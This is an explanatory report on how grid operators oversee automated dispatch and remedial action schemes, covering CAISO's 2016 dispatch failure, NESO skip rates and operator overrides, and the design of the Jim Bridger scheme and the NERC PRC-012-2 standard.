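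In 2020, PJM described a proposal under which a dispatch solution would take effect automatically if no dispatcher approved one within five minutes. PJM put this off for more study. Rebecca Carroll, its director of dispatch, argued that dispatchers must be free to issue a new solution at any moment, for instance after losing a large generator, when they have 15 minutes to recover. She also pointed to a failure at another balancing authority in 2016, where dispatchers could not override bad instructions. Both arguments are good reasons to let dispatchers intervene, but weaker reasons to require their approval, because the proposal would have left them free to approve a solution earlier, and PJM could have added a veto.

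It is also unclear how much dispatchers verify when they approve the computed dispatch. Carroll said they consider how well generators are following instructions, how closely load is tracking the forecast, and whether flows are under control. These checks show whether the inputs still match the grid, but nobody can confirm in five minutes that an optimisation over thousands of constraints has found the cheapest answer. PJM instead trusts the algorithm because it has used this kind of dispatch for more than two decades, trains dispatchers on a simulator before any change, and sometimes runs a new version alongside the old one without using its output, a practice known as shadow mode.

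### The failure of 9 November 2016

The balancing authority in Carroll's example was CAISO, and Traweek's presentation gives the timeline. Two related sets of data about network limits were no longer linked, so the market software received an inconsistent mix. From 11:15 its 15-minute runs, which also decide which generators start and stop, kept failing. The software used forecasts from the last good run instead, but these extended only to 13:00. At 12:23 a faulty run went through. The software treated the lack of results for the following hour as a decision to shut generators down, and it issued a large number of bad instructions, including 313 to start generators.

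Dispatchers spent the next hour trying to block the instructions and telephoning plants to cancel those already sent, but they missed too many. Shortly after 13:30, dispatch instructions cut generation by 2,500 MW over 12 minutes. At 13:45 the area control error (ACE) reached −3,227 MW, and frequency across the western grid fell to 59.834 Hz. The reliability coordinator ordered CAISO to disconnect 1,000 MW of customers. By then dispatchers had started an emergency dispatch that called for another 1,540 MW of generation, and the coordinator withdrew the order at 13:52.

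CAISO was outside its ACE limit for about 18 minutes. NERC's standard allows up to 30, so an area can comply even when its dispatch software fails badly.

Several safeguards had not worked as dispatchers expected. When they tried to abort an instruction, the system stopped it from reaching the plant but still passed it to the market software, which then had incorrect information about what the plants would do. An automatic check could block excessive dispatch instructions, but it did not cover start-ups and shutdowns. Operators' displays were slow to respond.

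CAISO repaired the data link and trained dispatchers to press abort before the countdown ended. By March 2017 it was also changing the software to reuse the last good solution when data was missing, and extending the automatic check to limit the number of start-ups and shutdowns. A simple check like this, which blocks a controller's action when it goes outside set limits, is called a runtime guard. *Lessons Learned Summary* (Hackman, 2017), written for NERC, recommends more broadly that a system operator or a plant operator should be able to override automated dispatch signals, and that staff should test those controls periodically.

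### What a plant owner may refuse

A base point is an instruction to a company, whose staff or control system still has to move the machine. This gives the grid one more check on a bad dispatch, though a narrow one. ERCOT must honour a restriction that an owner has placed on equipment to protect it, even if a dispatch instruction conflicts with that restriction. In an emergency, ERCOT's operators may ask for output outside a plant's normal range, but the manual describes this as a request. Under draft CAISO tariff language, a generator that receives a schedule below its minimum operating limit may stay at the minimum without penalty.

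These protections cover physical limits. An owner who only dislikes the price must reflect that in the offer before the dispatch run. ERCOT charges most generators that produce too far above or below their instructions, and its operators call the representatives of plants whose output is moving in the wrong direction.

### Why market rules strengthened computed dispatch

Inside a single utility, a dispatcher who ran the wrong plant wasted some of the company's fuel. In a market, the same decision moves money from one company to another, and the company that loses money will want to know why. A published formula is much easier to defend than a dispatcher's judgement, because the system operator can rerun it and show how it produced the result.

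Prices also give owners a reason to follow the dispatch. In the worked example, unit 1 receives $28 and has a marginal cost of $28 at 200 MW, so it would gain nothing by producing more. If every unit received $31, unit 1 would profit from raising its output to 275 MW, which would overload the line.

This only works if each instruction has a matching price, and many at PJM had none. PJM's pricing program ran every five minutes, but SCED ran more often, and dispatchers frequently approved more than one solution in an interval. In the first half of 2020, the pricing program used only 76% of the approved solutions. After PJM slowed automatic SCED runs to one every five minutes that June, the share rose to 90%. PJM also found that it was pricing the current interval with a solution calculated for ten minutes later, and asked regulators to let it align the two. Market rules thus gave PJM a financial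 reason to make its dispatchers' approvals more regular.

Errors in the calculation have financial consequences too, so markets need a procedure for correcting them. ERCOT's protocols list missing or stale input data, software faults and failed runs among the causes. They also include an operator leaving the emergency base points on after SCED has recovered, so that the instructions no longer match the prices. ERCOT must correct an error if it changes the price at any one generator's location by more than 5 cents per megawatt-hour, or if the total effect exceeds $500. Prices normally become final at 4 p.m. on the second business day. After that, a correction requires a decision by ERCOT's board or an outside authority such as the state's utility commission, and the board can act only on larger errors, such as one that changes a company's bill by more than 2% and $20,000.

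A correction comes after the generators have run, so it can change what companies pay each other but not the dispatch itself. The rules therefore settle the cost of a bad dispatch much better than they prevent one.

They also make departures from the computed result more visible, so a dispatcher who accepts that result has much less to explain. When a CAISO dispatcher adjusts the load forecast that goes into the market, the system automatically publishes the adjustment and the reason for it. For an operations audit by the accounting firm PwC, CAISO (2011) checked its staff's practice on six days against its published procedures for "exceptional dispatch", the instructions that dispatchers issue outside the normal market process.

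## When and why do operators override automated dispatch?

Failures like CAISO's in 2016 are rare, but operators also override computed dispatch on ordinary days. An override is an operator's decision to replace, bias or stop what an automated function has computed. Market models are simpler than the grid, and all independent system operators let their staff adjust the models' inputs and outputs, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026).

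### Five kinds of intervention

The earlier two-unit example of security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) can show where each kind of intervention enters the computation. The load is 500 MW and the line from unit 1 is limited to 200 MW, so unit 2 supplies the remaining 300 MW and the price at the customers' location is $31.

| Intervention | Where it enters | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
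| Biasing the load forecast | Input to the run | Adding 20 MW raises unit 2 to 320 MW and the price to $31.40 |
| Committing or holding a plant | Input: the software must treat the plant as running | A third plant held at 50 MW near the customers cuts unit 2 to 250 MW and the price to $30 |
| Changing a line limit | Constraint in the run | Lowering the limit by 5% moves 10 MW to unit 2 and raises the price to $31.20 |
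| Blocking an instruction | Output, after the run | Unit 2 stays where it was, and other generators must cover the difference |
| Dispatching by hand | Output, or in place of the run | A plant receives a target that the software did not choose |

In the first three cases, the software still calculates the cheapest dispatch, but for a problem the operator has altered. In the last two, the operator changes the instructions the plant receives. If nobody enters the change in the market software, its next run starts from wrong figures, as happened at CAISO in 2016.

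Holding a plant on also has a cost that the market price does not cover. Suppose the third plant's energy costs $40 per megawatt-hour. At a price of $30 it loses $500 an hour, and the system operator makes up the loss with a separate payment called uplift. The other generators earn less because the extra plant has pushed the price down by a dollar.

### Load adjustments and exceptional dispatch in California

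CAISO's operators bias the load forecast most heavily in the evening. In 2025 they added an average of about 1,400 MW to the 15-minute forecast for the hour ending at 7 p.m., but only 430 MW to the five-minute forecast. The 15-minute runs also determine which generators start, so the larger adjustment brings on plants that the five-minute dispatch does not fully use. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring says operators make such adjustments to create this kind of spare capacity and to correct for inaccuracies in the model. The adjustments also make evening prices higher in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute one.

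The evening adjustments were about 400 MW smaller than in 2023 and 2024. Morning adjustments grew from a peak of about 70 MW in 2024 to about 770 MW. Some of the largest adjustments had obvious triggers. Most midday adjustments of 2,500 MW or more came on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was unusually low and generators deviated from their instructions. Many of the evening outliers came during a record heat wave in late May.

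Exceptional dispatch, in which CAISO's operators start or move a plant outside the market, supplied energy equal to 0.41% of load in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024. Very little of this energy appears to come from operators disagreeing with the software about which plant is cheaper. About 59% of it came from plants that operators had ordered to run at minimum output, often to support voltage. The day-ahead market model does not directly include some reliability requirements, so it may not start enough plants in the right places. Another 28% came from plants whose bids were below the market price, so the market would probably have bought that energy anyway. The remaining 13% was priced above the market, and the main reason operators logged for it was testing new plants.

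The volume of exceptional dispatch is a poor guide to its cost. CAISO recorded 136,833 megawatt-hours (MWh) in February 2026 and paid $0.46 million in uplift. In March it recorded almost the same volume, 134,011 MWh, but paid $6.5 million. The total for May was 99,720 MWh. All three totals are well above the roughly 70,000 MWh a month that the monitor's percentage for 2025 implies, so either operators have been intervening more or the two series count different things. CAISO blamed a planned transmission outage for spikes on 24 to 26 December 2025.

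### How Great Britain counts skips

In Great Britain, owners of generators and batteries schedule their own output, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) buys changes to those schedules in a market called the Balancing Mechanism. An offer is a price for producing more or consuming less, and a bid is a price for producing less or consuming more. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as a case where the control room accepts an action at a higher price than an alternative it could have taken.

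To calculate the skip rate, NESO adds up the volume its control room accepted in each five-minute period, separately for bids and offers. It then finds the cheapest available units that could have supplied the same volume and labels them "in merit". The skip rate is the share of this in-merit volume that the control room did not accept. In an example from NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), the control room needs 5 MWh and each unit offers 1 MWh, so the five cheapest units are in merit. The control room accepts the cheapest unit, the second, the fifth, the sixth and the ninth. It skipped the third and fourth, so the skip rate is 40%.

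The result depends heavily on which units count as available. NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) sets out five stages of exclusions. The headline rate applies all five, which leave out:

- offers from wind farms, which cannot raise their output on request;
- actions that NESO took to relieve a network constraint or for another system reason, and alternatives that would have made a constraint worse;
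- actions that would reverse an instruction the unit already has;
- idle units that need at least 31 minutes' notice, or that must run or stay off for at least that long;
- pumped-storage plants switching directly between pumping and generating.

NESO applies a 5% safety margin to constraint limits in this calculation. It leaves out trades over interconnectors with other countries and does not account for how fast a unit can change its output.

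The exclusions reduce the accepted volume from 22,600 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to 5,000 GWh after the fifth stage, and the skipped volume from 14,500 to 2,000 GWh, according to figures NESO presented in January 2026. This lowers the rate from about 64% to 40%. A newer sixth stage removes units providing frequency response and lowers the rate to about 37%, but NESO leaves this stage out of its headline rate.

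### What has happened to the rate

NESO's documents confirm that the skip rate fell overall during 2025. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, by Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, gives 43% for January and 32% for December. The January 2026 forum slides also put the rate at 32%, after a fall of about ten percentage points. In *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, a letter to the industry, Dyke (2026) set a target average of 30% for January to June 2026. The actual average was 31%, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), but the rate rose from 30% in May to 35% in June and 39% in July. The July rate was still 2.4 points lower than a year earlier, so some of the rise may be seasonal.

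The half-year averages for batteries, 49% in early 2025 and 38% in early 2026, come from ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. They are plausible given NESO's June 2026 figures of 39% for battery bids and 40% for battery offers. The improvement did not last into July 2026, when the battery rate was about 44%, the same as in July 2025. Over that year, the in-merit battery volume grew from 138 to 374 GWh and the skipped volume from 61 to 166 GWh.

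Outside analysts' figures can be much worse than NESO's own. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* reports that NESO accepted only 5% of in-merit battery offers in August 2026, though it apparently uses a different measure from NESO's.

### Sending instructions in bulk

NESO's control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about 280 an hour. Since December 2023 it has used software called the Open Balancing Platform, which calculates an optimised set of instructions for batteries and small generating units and can send hundreds of them on one command. Operators therefore no longer need to handle each small unit separately.

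Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily volume of battery dispatch rose by 425% and the number of battery instructions by 1,347%, according to NESO. The average instruction therefore shrank to about a third of its former size. Software can easily send many small instructions, but they take up a lot of an operator's time.

The platform can cause a skip without any operator overriding it, because it is designed to minimise total cost, which does not always mean taking the cheapest unit in every five minutes. Suppose a generator has a cheap offer for one half-hour but needs time to ramp up and down. To use it fully in that half-hour, NESO must also buy some of its output just before and after, at a higher price. This can be the cheapest plan overall, but the skip-rate calculation counts the higher-priced purchases as out of merit and some cheaper unit as skipped.

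### Avoidable skips and their cost

NESO regards a skip as unavoidable if it results from the physical limits of a unit or the network, and accepts that minimising cost over a whole day will also cause some skips. Avoidable skips are those that better software, control-room practice or market rules could prevent. In January 2026 NESO estimated that the lowest achievable skip rate was at least 21%, though it based this on a simplified analysis with limited data. If the estimate is right, at most 11 percentage points of the 32% skip rate in December 2025 were avoidable, or about a third of skips.

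The two can be hard to tell apart when a battery is behind a constraint. When a region is producing more power than its lines can carry away, NESO may instruct a battery there to stop exporting. The battery keeps its energy, and its owner has a strong incentive to try to sell it again in the next half-hour, so NESO has to intervene again. An operator who expects this may cut the output of a more expensive generator instead. This counts as a skip under a five-minute test, even if it lowers the cost of the whole episode.

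The headline skip rate excludes actions to manage constraints, so NESO developed a separate method for them, described in *Skip Rates Behind Active Thermal Constraints* (2026). In October 2026, NESO also began consulting on options that include dispatching generators ahead of batteries behind these constraints, which would replace operators' judgement with a rule.

NESO calculates from the sixth-stage data that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025. That was 3.5% of the cost of energy balancing in the Balancing Mechanism, a small share given that the control room skipped more than a third of the in-merit volume. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) repeated the calculation and got identical results, but did not check the underlying list of in-merit units. The true cost is probably lower, because the method assumes perfect foresight and treats each five-minute period as independent.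 NESO singles out pumped storage as having a disproportionate effect on the cost.

### Missing constraints or human habit?

Operators may override automated dispatch because they know of constraints the model lacks, or because they are overworked, set in their ways or too cautious. If the model is incomplete, adding the missing data should reduce overrides, and different operators should act alike in the same conditions. If the cause is workload, habit or caution, overrides should vary between operators, increase when there are more instructions to send, and continue after the model improves. The cleanest test would be to give a new tool or new data to some shifts and not others, and compare how often they override.

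NESO has not had a good central record of operators' reasons. According to a project description published by the Energy Networks Association, the trade body for Britain's network companies, it is impractical to study each decision directly because there are so many. The project team instead planned to build models that predict how many instructions the control room issues, and then examine which factors drive the predictions. This can show the conditions in which operators act, but not their reasons.

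NESO investigated 25 hypotheses about the causes of skips and finished rating the main ones in April 2026. It generally rated an effect as strong if the skip rate changed by more than 2% and weak if it changed by less than 0.5%. Some of the strong effects in NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* came from the calculation wrongly counting units as available when they were providing frequency response or held reserve contracts. The control room had good reason not to use these units. Another strong effect came from operators accepting expensive units in one zone while cheaper ones went unused in another.

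NESO rated the effect of individual operators' decisions as weak. An operator's total experience also made little difference. NESO found a moderate relationship for operators with few shifts in the data, but warned that this analysis had clear limitations.

This is weaker evidence against the second explanation than it first appears, because comparing operators with each other can only detect habits that differ between them. It would miss a habit that everyone in the control room had learned, such as holding batteries back before the evening peak. NESO did find a moderate effect from operators keeping spare capacity ahead of the peak, with a clear pattern for some units. It also suggested that in June and July 2026 operators may have kept batteries in reserve and committed slower plants earlier, which left more batteries skipped when conditions changed. The skip rate cannot show whether that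 caution was sensible at the time or excessive.

Software was also one of the moderate causes of skips. Both the Open Balancing Platform and the dispatch advice from NESO's older system contributed, so operators may have caused some skips by following the software. NESO's attempt to analyse all the causes together was inconclusive, and the share of skips due to each is still unknown.

Battery dispatch grew after NESO introduced bulk instructions, which suggests that workload had been limiting it. But the effect of bulk instructions is hard to isolate, because the battery fleet was also growing and NESO made other changes, including adding a full-time battery dispatcher.

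Utilities across the western United States take part in CAISO's real-time market, and their operators can adjust their own load forecasts. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring found that CAISO's operators adjust the 15-minute forecast unusually often and heavily compared with the others. This could be a local habit, or a response to California's steep evening ramp as solar output disappears.

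In May 2026, CAISO's day-ahead market began buying reserves specifically to cover forecast errors. Operators had previously covered these errors by raising the load figure used to commit extra plants. They made significantly fewer of these adjustments from May to July than a year earlier (Hildebrandt, 2026, *Department of Market Monitoring update memo Aug 2026*). This is what one would expect if operators had been supplying something the market lacked, but the comparison covers only two summers, and the weather or other changes may explain some of the difference.

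On balance, there is better evidence that operators override automated dispatch because of missing constraints and products than out of individual habit. Whether caution shared by a whole control room also leads to overrides is largely untested, but NESO's results give some reason to suspect that it does.

### Override rates and automatic authority

Neither the British nor the Californian figures measure how often people overrule a computer. Some British skips come from the software itself, and the rate covers only a small part of the power system. The 241 GWh that NESO skipped in July 2026 was 39% of the relevant balancing volume, but national demand that month stayed between 12.9 and 31.0 GW, so the skips amounted to only 1% to 2.5% of the electricity people used. CAISO's figure of 0.41% understates human intervention because it omits load adjustments, which can change the output of many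 plants at once without anyone dispatching them by hand.

A function has automatic authority if its output takes effect when the operator does nothing, so even an accurate override rate would not show whether it has that authority. CAISO's dispatch instructions go out unless a dispatcher aborts them in time. Its operators have made large forecast adjustments since 2017, but the software still sets each plant's output and sends out the result. An advisory tool has no authority, even if operators accept its advice 99% of the time. Such a high acceptance rate may mean that the advice is good, or that operators have stopped checking it, which is known as automation bias.

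Frequent overrides do show that operators have a working way to intervene and think they need it.

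## What made remedial action schemes acceptable as automatic controls?

A dispatcher has minutes to override a computed dispatch they distrust, but usually has no time to override a remedial action scheme (RAS), which has a predefined trigger and response. A RAS may trip generators, cut off customers or switch lines. Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* reports 552 of these schemes in North America, about half of them in the western region, using figures from 2013 and 2016.

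One of the best-documented remedial action schemes protects the grid around the Jim Bridger Power Plant, a coal-fired station in Wyoming. In *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS*, Miller, Schloss and colleagues (2009) describe the version that entered service that year. They worked for PacifiCorp, which operates the plant, and for the scheme's supplier, so their account is more reliable on the scheme's design than on its performance.

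### Why the plant cannot wait for a person

The Jim Bridger plant has four units of about 530 MW each and sends most of its power west over three long 345-kilovolt (kV) lines. If a short circuit occurs on one of these lines near the plant, the voltage collapses and the generators can no longer deliver much power. Steam keeps driving the turbines, so the generators speed up. Relays soon disconnect the faulted line, but this leaves the plant with a weaker connection to the rest of the grid, and its rotors swing against it. The swings die away at low output, but at high output they can grow until the generators fall out of step with the grid.

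The western region's rules allow the voltage to drop by at most 30% on the first swing. To stay within that limit after the worst faults, the plant has to shed generation within five cycles (83 milliseconds) of the start of the fault. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on.

The alternative is to send less power. If the whole scheme is out of service, the plant must cut its output from a maximum of about 2,200 MW to 1,300 MW. The scheme therefore lets the owners sell up to 900 MW that they would otherwise have to hold back in case a line failed. The plant has needed such a scheme since it opened in the early 1970s. Consultants still make the same economic argument to regulators. In *Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation*, Levitt, Thomas and colleagues (2026) told FERC's staff that such schemes let power flow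 up to a line's full capacity, with no headroom set aside for contingencies.

### From study to trip

Starting years before any fault, planners simulate the loss of each important line under many conditions and work out how much power the plant can safely be sending when that line is lost. They turn the results into hundreds of thousands of coefficients, with separate values for each season, and engineers load these into the controllers.

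Every 200 milliseconds, the controllers read the power flows and check which lines, capacitors and other equipment are in service. From these measurements and the stored coefficients, they calculate an arming level for each of up to 64 contingencies. This is the flow above which that contingency would require a trip. In most cases, the amount to shed is:

G = F − AL − X

- G is the generation to shed, in megawatts.
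- F is the plant's output or the flow on its western lines, depending on the contingency.
- AL is the arming level.
- X is whatever the scheme has already shed in the last five seconds.

Suppose 2,200 MW is flowing west and the arming level for a severe fault on one line is 1,700 MW. The scheme would have to shed 500 MW, and tripping one unit at its full output of 530 MW would be enough. If a second line then failed within five seconds, and the stored requirement for that loss was 900 MW, the scheme would subtract the 530 MW it had just shed to avoid tripping far too much, and would need to shed only another 370 MW.

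The controllers also choose the units in advance and store the result in a table that matches each contingency to its action, so when a line fails, the scheme only has to look up the action. Relays detect a severe fault close to the plant in about 16 milliseconds. The scheme takes less than 17 milliseconds to collect the signals, compare them and send the trip, and the generator's breaker opens about 25 milliseconds later. That adds up to 58 milliseconds, leaving 25 to spare.

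The scheme deliberately waits before tripping a unit, in case the fault gets worse. The most common fault involves only one of a line's three phases, but it can develop into a worse one before the relays clear it. If the scheme tripped a small unit at once, it might have to trip another moments later. Signals about distant lines also take longer to arrive, but studies found that the plant could tolerate the delay.

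PacifiCorp later added wind farms to the scheme. In *Upgrading PacifiCorp’s Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021) studied a case with heavy wind output and lower coal output, in which a severe fault that took out one 345 kV line required tripping 498 MW. The wind farms are electrically farther away, so tripping them helps less. In the simulation, tripping 627 MW of wind had about the same effect on voltage as tripping 497 MW of coal generation, and the engineers settled on a ratio of 1.3 MW of wind to 1 MW of coal. They also found that the coal units had to trip within five cycles, while the wind farms could take eight.

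The scheme can take only a few actions. It can trip any of the four coal units and, since the update, three wind farms, and it can send switching signals to capacitors at three substations. It may trip no more than two coal units for the contingencies it detects in one scan, which limits the damage from an error.

### What operators still control

Operators can choose which coal units the scheme should trip, and the software chooses only if they do not. They supply the ratio between wind and coal, can see on a screen what the scheme would do for every contingency, and can take the equipment out of service. But nobody approves the trip or the arming levels, which change five times a second.

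The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the transmission grid in the north-western United States, kept people involved in arming longer. According to BPA's *Grid Mod* (2020), operators on most of its grid selected by hand, once an hour, which generators would trip after a contingency. They selected generators in large blocks, with generous margins. BPA automated arming along one corridor in 2017 and then set out to do the same across its grid, because wind, solar and five-minute markets were changing flows faster than hourly arming could follow. It also expected automation to reduce arming errors. BPA's *Grid Mod Portfolio Close Out Plan* lists 11 August 2021 as the date for the arming project, apparently when it was completed.

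BPA automated tripping long before it automated arming, the decision to prepare for a trip. The hourly human decision was the less accurate part of the process, and replacing it let BPA match the armed generation more closely to what the grid needed. *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Setting for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, goes further and tests ways to adjust the coefficients of the Jim Bridger scheme to near-real-time conditions.

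### Failing to act and acting wrongly

A scheme can fail to trip a generator when it should, or trip one when it should not. Engineers call protection against the first error "dependability" and protection against the second "security." At Jim Bridger, a missed trip could lead to a blackout. A false trip suddenly disconnects a 530 MW coal unit, which is expensive and makes the unit less reliable.

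Duplicating equipment does not alone solve both problems. Suppose controllers fail independently, and each has a 1% chance per fault of missing a needed trip and a 1% chance of calling for an unneeded one. These figures are invented, but they show how the choice of logic matters.

| Logic | Chance of missing a needed trip | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
| Two controllers, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
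| Two controllers, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three controllers, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two groups of three, either group can trip | 0.000009% | 0.06% |

When either of two controllers can trip, the scheme misses a needed trip only if both fail (a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 if each has an independent 0.01 chance of failing), but a mistake by either one causes a false trip. Requiring both to agree makes false trips less likely but missed trips more likely. Three controllers with a majority vote make both kinds of error less likely than a single controller does.

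Jim Bridger uses the arrangement in the last row. It has two separate systems, each with three controllers that vote on the inputs, the calculations and the outputs. The lines have about 42 faults a year, and most need no trip. At the invented error rates, two controllers that could each trip on their own would cause almost one false trip a year, while the full design would cause one in about 40 years.

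The two systems can still plan different actions because their meters give slightly different readings. Miller and colleagues report that this happened quite often in testing, especially near a tripping threshold. One system might trip unit 1 and the other unit 2, and the plant would lose both. A supervisory processor therefore compares the two tables of planned actions before any fault occurs. If they differ, it lets only the system with the healthier equipment act.

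Voting protects much less against a mistake in the design. All six controllers run the same logic, so a wrong coefficient would produce six matching wrong answers. If such a mistake caused the scheme to miss even one needed trip in a thousand, its failure rate would be more than 10,000 times the rate in the last row of the table. The supervisory units use different hardware and software from their backups, but they check whether the systems agree, not whether the planners' studies were right.

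### Safe states and tests

The scheme checks itself continuously. Each device has an alarm contact that closes if the device loses power or fails, and other devices monitor that contact. The software rejects a reading that is out of range or comes from failed equipment and searches for a valid one. The output contacts stay open unless the scheme orders a trip, so a dead controller does not disconnect a generator.

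NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, the text of reliability standard PRC-012-2 and its supporting material, similarly advises that noise or the loss of a communication channel should not set a scheme off. This protects against false trips but not against missed ones, since a scheme that has stopped working leaves the plant exposed. When the whole scheme is lost, people therefore have to reduce the plant's output to bring the grid to a condition that is safe without the scheme.

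Engineers look for design mistakes by connecting one of the two systems to a simulator while the other stays in service. The simulator can replay recorded or invented faults, and it can run hundreds of them in a few hours. For the wind update, planners wrote down the correct action for each of 130 cases before running them. The tests revealed some situations in which the scheme's actions had to change. After installation, each updated system ran briefly in shadow mode, unable to trip anything, while staff checked its calculations and decisions. The changeover took four weeks.

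A fixed list of contingencies makes this kind of testing practical because engineers know the right answer in each case. They can still omit a case or rely on a study that does not match the real grid.

### PRC-012-2 as a procedure

For years, utilities operated these schemes under regional review processes that differed widely, and some regions used their own definitions of a scheme. In 2007, FERC declined to make several of NERC's original standards enforceable, objecting that they required the regions to write procedures but specified little about what the procedures should contain. By then, Jim Bridger had been running with a scheme for more than 30 years. The schemes had therefore become acceptable before PRC-012-2, which sets out in one place what the industry now expects of them.

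| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Submit design data and studies | Owner | Before a scheme enters service, changes its function or retires |
| Review the scheme | Reliability coordinator | Within four months, unless they agree otherwise |
| Resolve every reliability issue | Owner | Before the scheme enters service |
| Evaluate the scheme against the current grid | Planning coordinator | At least once every five full calendar years |
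| Analyse each operation, or failure to operate | Owner | Within 120 days, unless they agree otherwise |
| Write a plan to correct any deficiency | Owner | Within six months |
| Carry out the plan | Owner | On the plan's own timetable |
| Test the scheme's functions | Owner | At least every 6 years, or every 12 for a limited-impact scheme |
| Update a database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least every 12 months |

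The owner's submission has to list the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes, the studies that support them and the consequences if it acts by mistake. NERC gave the review to the reliability coordinator because it sees the widest area and is less likely than the owner or its business partners to have an interest in the result. The coordinator makes the final decision. Each company that owns part of a scheme is responsible for that part's compliance.

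The owner needs a new review for an adjustment only if it is a functional change. Adding a third line to the two that a scheme monitors is a functional change, but lowering an arming threshold from 500 to 450 MW is not if nothing else about the scheme changes.

After a scheme operates, its owner must determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had any harmful side effects. A correct operation also counts as a functional test of the parts involved. Owners can test the other parts in segments, so they do not have to trip a power station to meet the testing requirement.

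Two of the requirements deal with the errors in the probability example. If any single component fails when the scheme is supposed to act, the grid must still meet the planning standards for that event. If any single component malfunctions and sets off the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, avoid cascading outages, and stay within its equipment and voltage limits.

An owner can meet the first requirement without duplicate equipment. The owner can arm more generation than necessary, so that enough trips even if one breaker does not open, or rely on an operator's backup action if the overloaded equipment can withstand the overload that long. Over-arming may increase the harm if everything trips by mistake. Over-arming can also stop working as the grid changes, which is one reason for the five-year evaluation. The planning standards set no performance requirement for the most extreme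 events, so a scheme that covers only those events does not need to survive a component failure.

A "limited impact" scheme is exempt from both single-component requirements. To qualify, it must be unable to cause or contribute to cascading outages or instability on the main grid, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act. An example is a scheme that sheds generation to relieve one overloaded line, if studies have found that the overload would affect only a contained area. The planning coordinator must check at each evaluation that the scheme still qualifies. NERC reasons that redundancy in these schemes would add complexity with little benefit. The probability example supports this, since extra equipment can create more ways to trip by mistake.

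PRC-012-2 took effect on 1 January 2021 and is still in force. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), an August 2026 presentation for Texas RE, lists the standard's compliance dates and shows no replacement among the standards due to take effect. The first five-year evaluations of existing schemes were due by 1 January 2026. The first functional tests of schemes with more than limited impact are not due until 1 January 2027, so it is too early to judge how much the standard has improved performance.

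### How often schemes arm, operate and fail

Few public performance figures are available. BPA's *Power Services*, an undated notice on its website, reports that its "High Gen Drop" scheme was armed 47.1% of the time over three years, with monthly figures between 9.8% and 99.9%, so the grid was relying on automatic tripping for nearly half of all hours. These figures don't measure how often the scheme tripped generators or whether it did so correctly.

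There seems to be no published misoperation rate for remedial action schemes across North America, and PRC-012-2 makes it hard for an outsider to calculate one. Owners have to send their analysis to the reliability coordinator only if they find a deficiency, and the required database entries do not include the number of operations or errors. Henneberg and Erwin add that the failure of one half of a duplicated scheme does not count as an incorrect operation if the other half works. A failure to arm does not count either if no contingency follows. These rules make sense for judging whether the grid was protected, but they exclude many of the component failures needed to estimate a scheme's true reliability.

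The case for trusting these schemes therefore rests more on their design, testing and long use than on published statistics.

### The blackout of September 2011

On 8 September 2011, a 500 kV line in the south-western United States faulted and tripped during maintenance. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, Mexico, had lost power, some for up to 12 hours (Mirheydar, 2012, *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*).

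The lost line's power moved onto other lines, where it lowered voltages and overloaded transformers. More lines and generators tripped. During this cascade, a remedial action scheme operated, as did a separation scheme known as "Safety Net", which was designed to cut a connection between two areas. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) explains that just before the blackout, all the power for San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico was coming through one remaining route, Path 44, south of the San Onofre nuclear plant. The heavy flow triggered the separation scheme at San Onofre, which cut that route, and San Diego and Baja California lost power.

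The separation scheme produced this result without malfunctioning. It opened the connection in response to a heavy flow, which might have protected the rest of the grid, but the area on the other side depended on that connection for its supply. The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012) treated the failure to study such wider effects beforehand as part of the problem. Voting and duplicate controllers would not have helped, because they make a scheme more likely to carry out its rule correctly, even when the rule is wrong for the situation.

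The name of a scheme can also affect whether anyone reviews it. Mirheydar lists the "Safety Net" separately from the remedial action scheme, a term the regions defined differently in those years. NERC's newer definition covers any scheme that detects predetermined conditions and automatically takes corrective action, with 14 listed exclusions.

### Do the schemes interact too much?

Critics worry that each new scheme makes the grid harder to understand. A scheme that trips a generator changes the flows that other schemes measure. One that switches lines can change the current in a later short circuit, so relays that depend on that current may respond differently. The western region had 282 schemes in 2016, which makes 39,621 possible pairs. In most pairs, the schemes are too far apart to affect each other, but engineers have to know which pairs are close enough to interact.

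Jim Bridger is part of such a pair. *Idaho Power RAS* (Vaughn, Schloss and colleagues, 2010) describes a neighbouring installation that runs two separate schemes on one set of hardware and can signal Jim Bridger to trip generation after a line fails in Idaho. The two companies designed this link deliberately and gave it a limit that an accidental interaction lacks, blocking further requests once Idaho Power has tripped two units within 30 minutes.

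Supporters reply that the alternatives are also costly. A utility without a scheme has to build more lines or leave some capacity on existing lines unused. PRC-012-2 also requires the owner, the reliability coordinator and the planning coordinator to look for harmful interactions, and it lets neighbouring companies see basic information about each other's schemes through the database. Planning coordinators can recommend retiring a scheme that the grid no longer needs.

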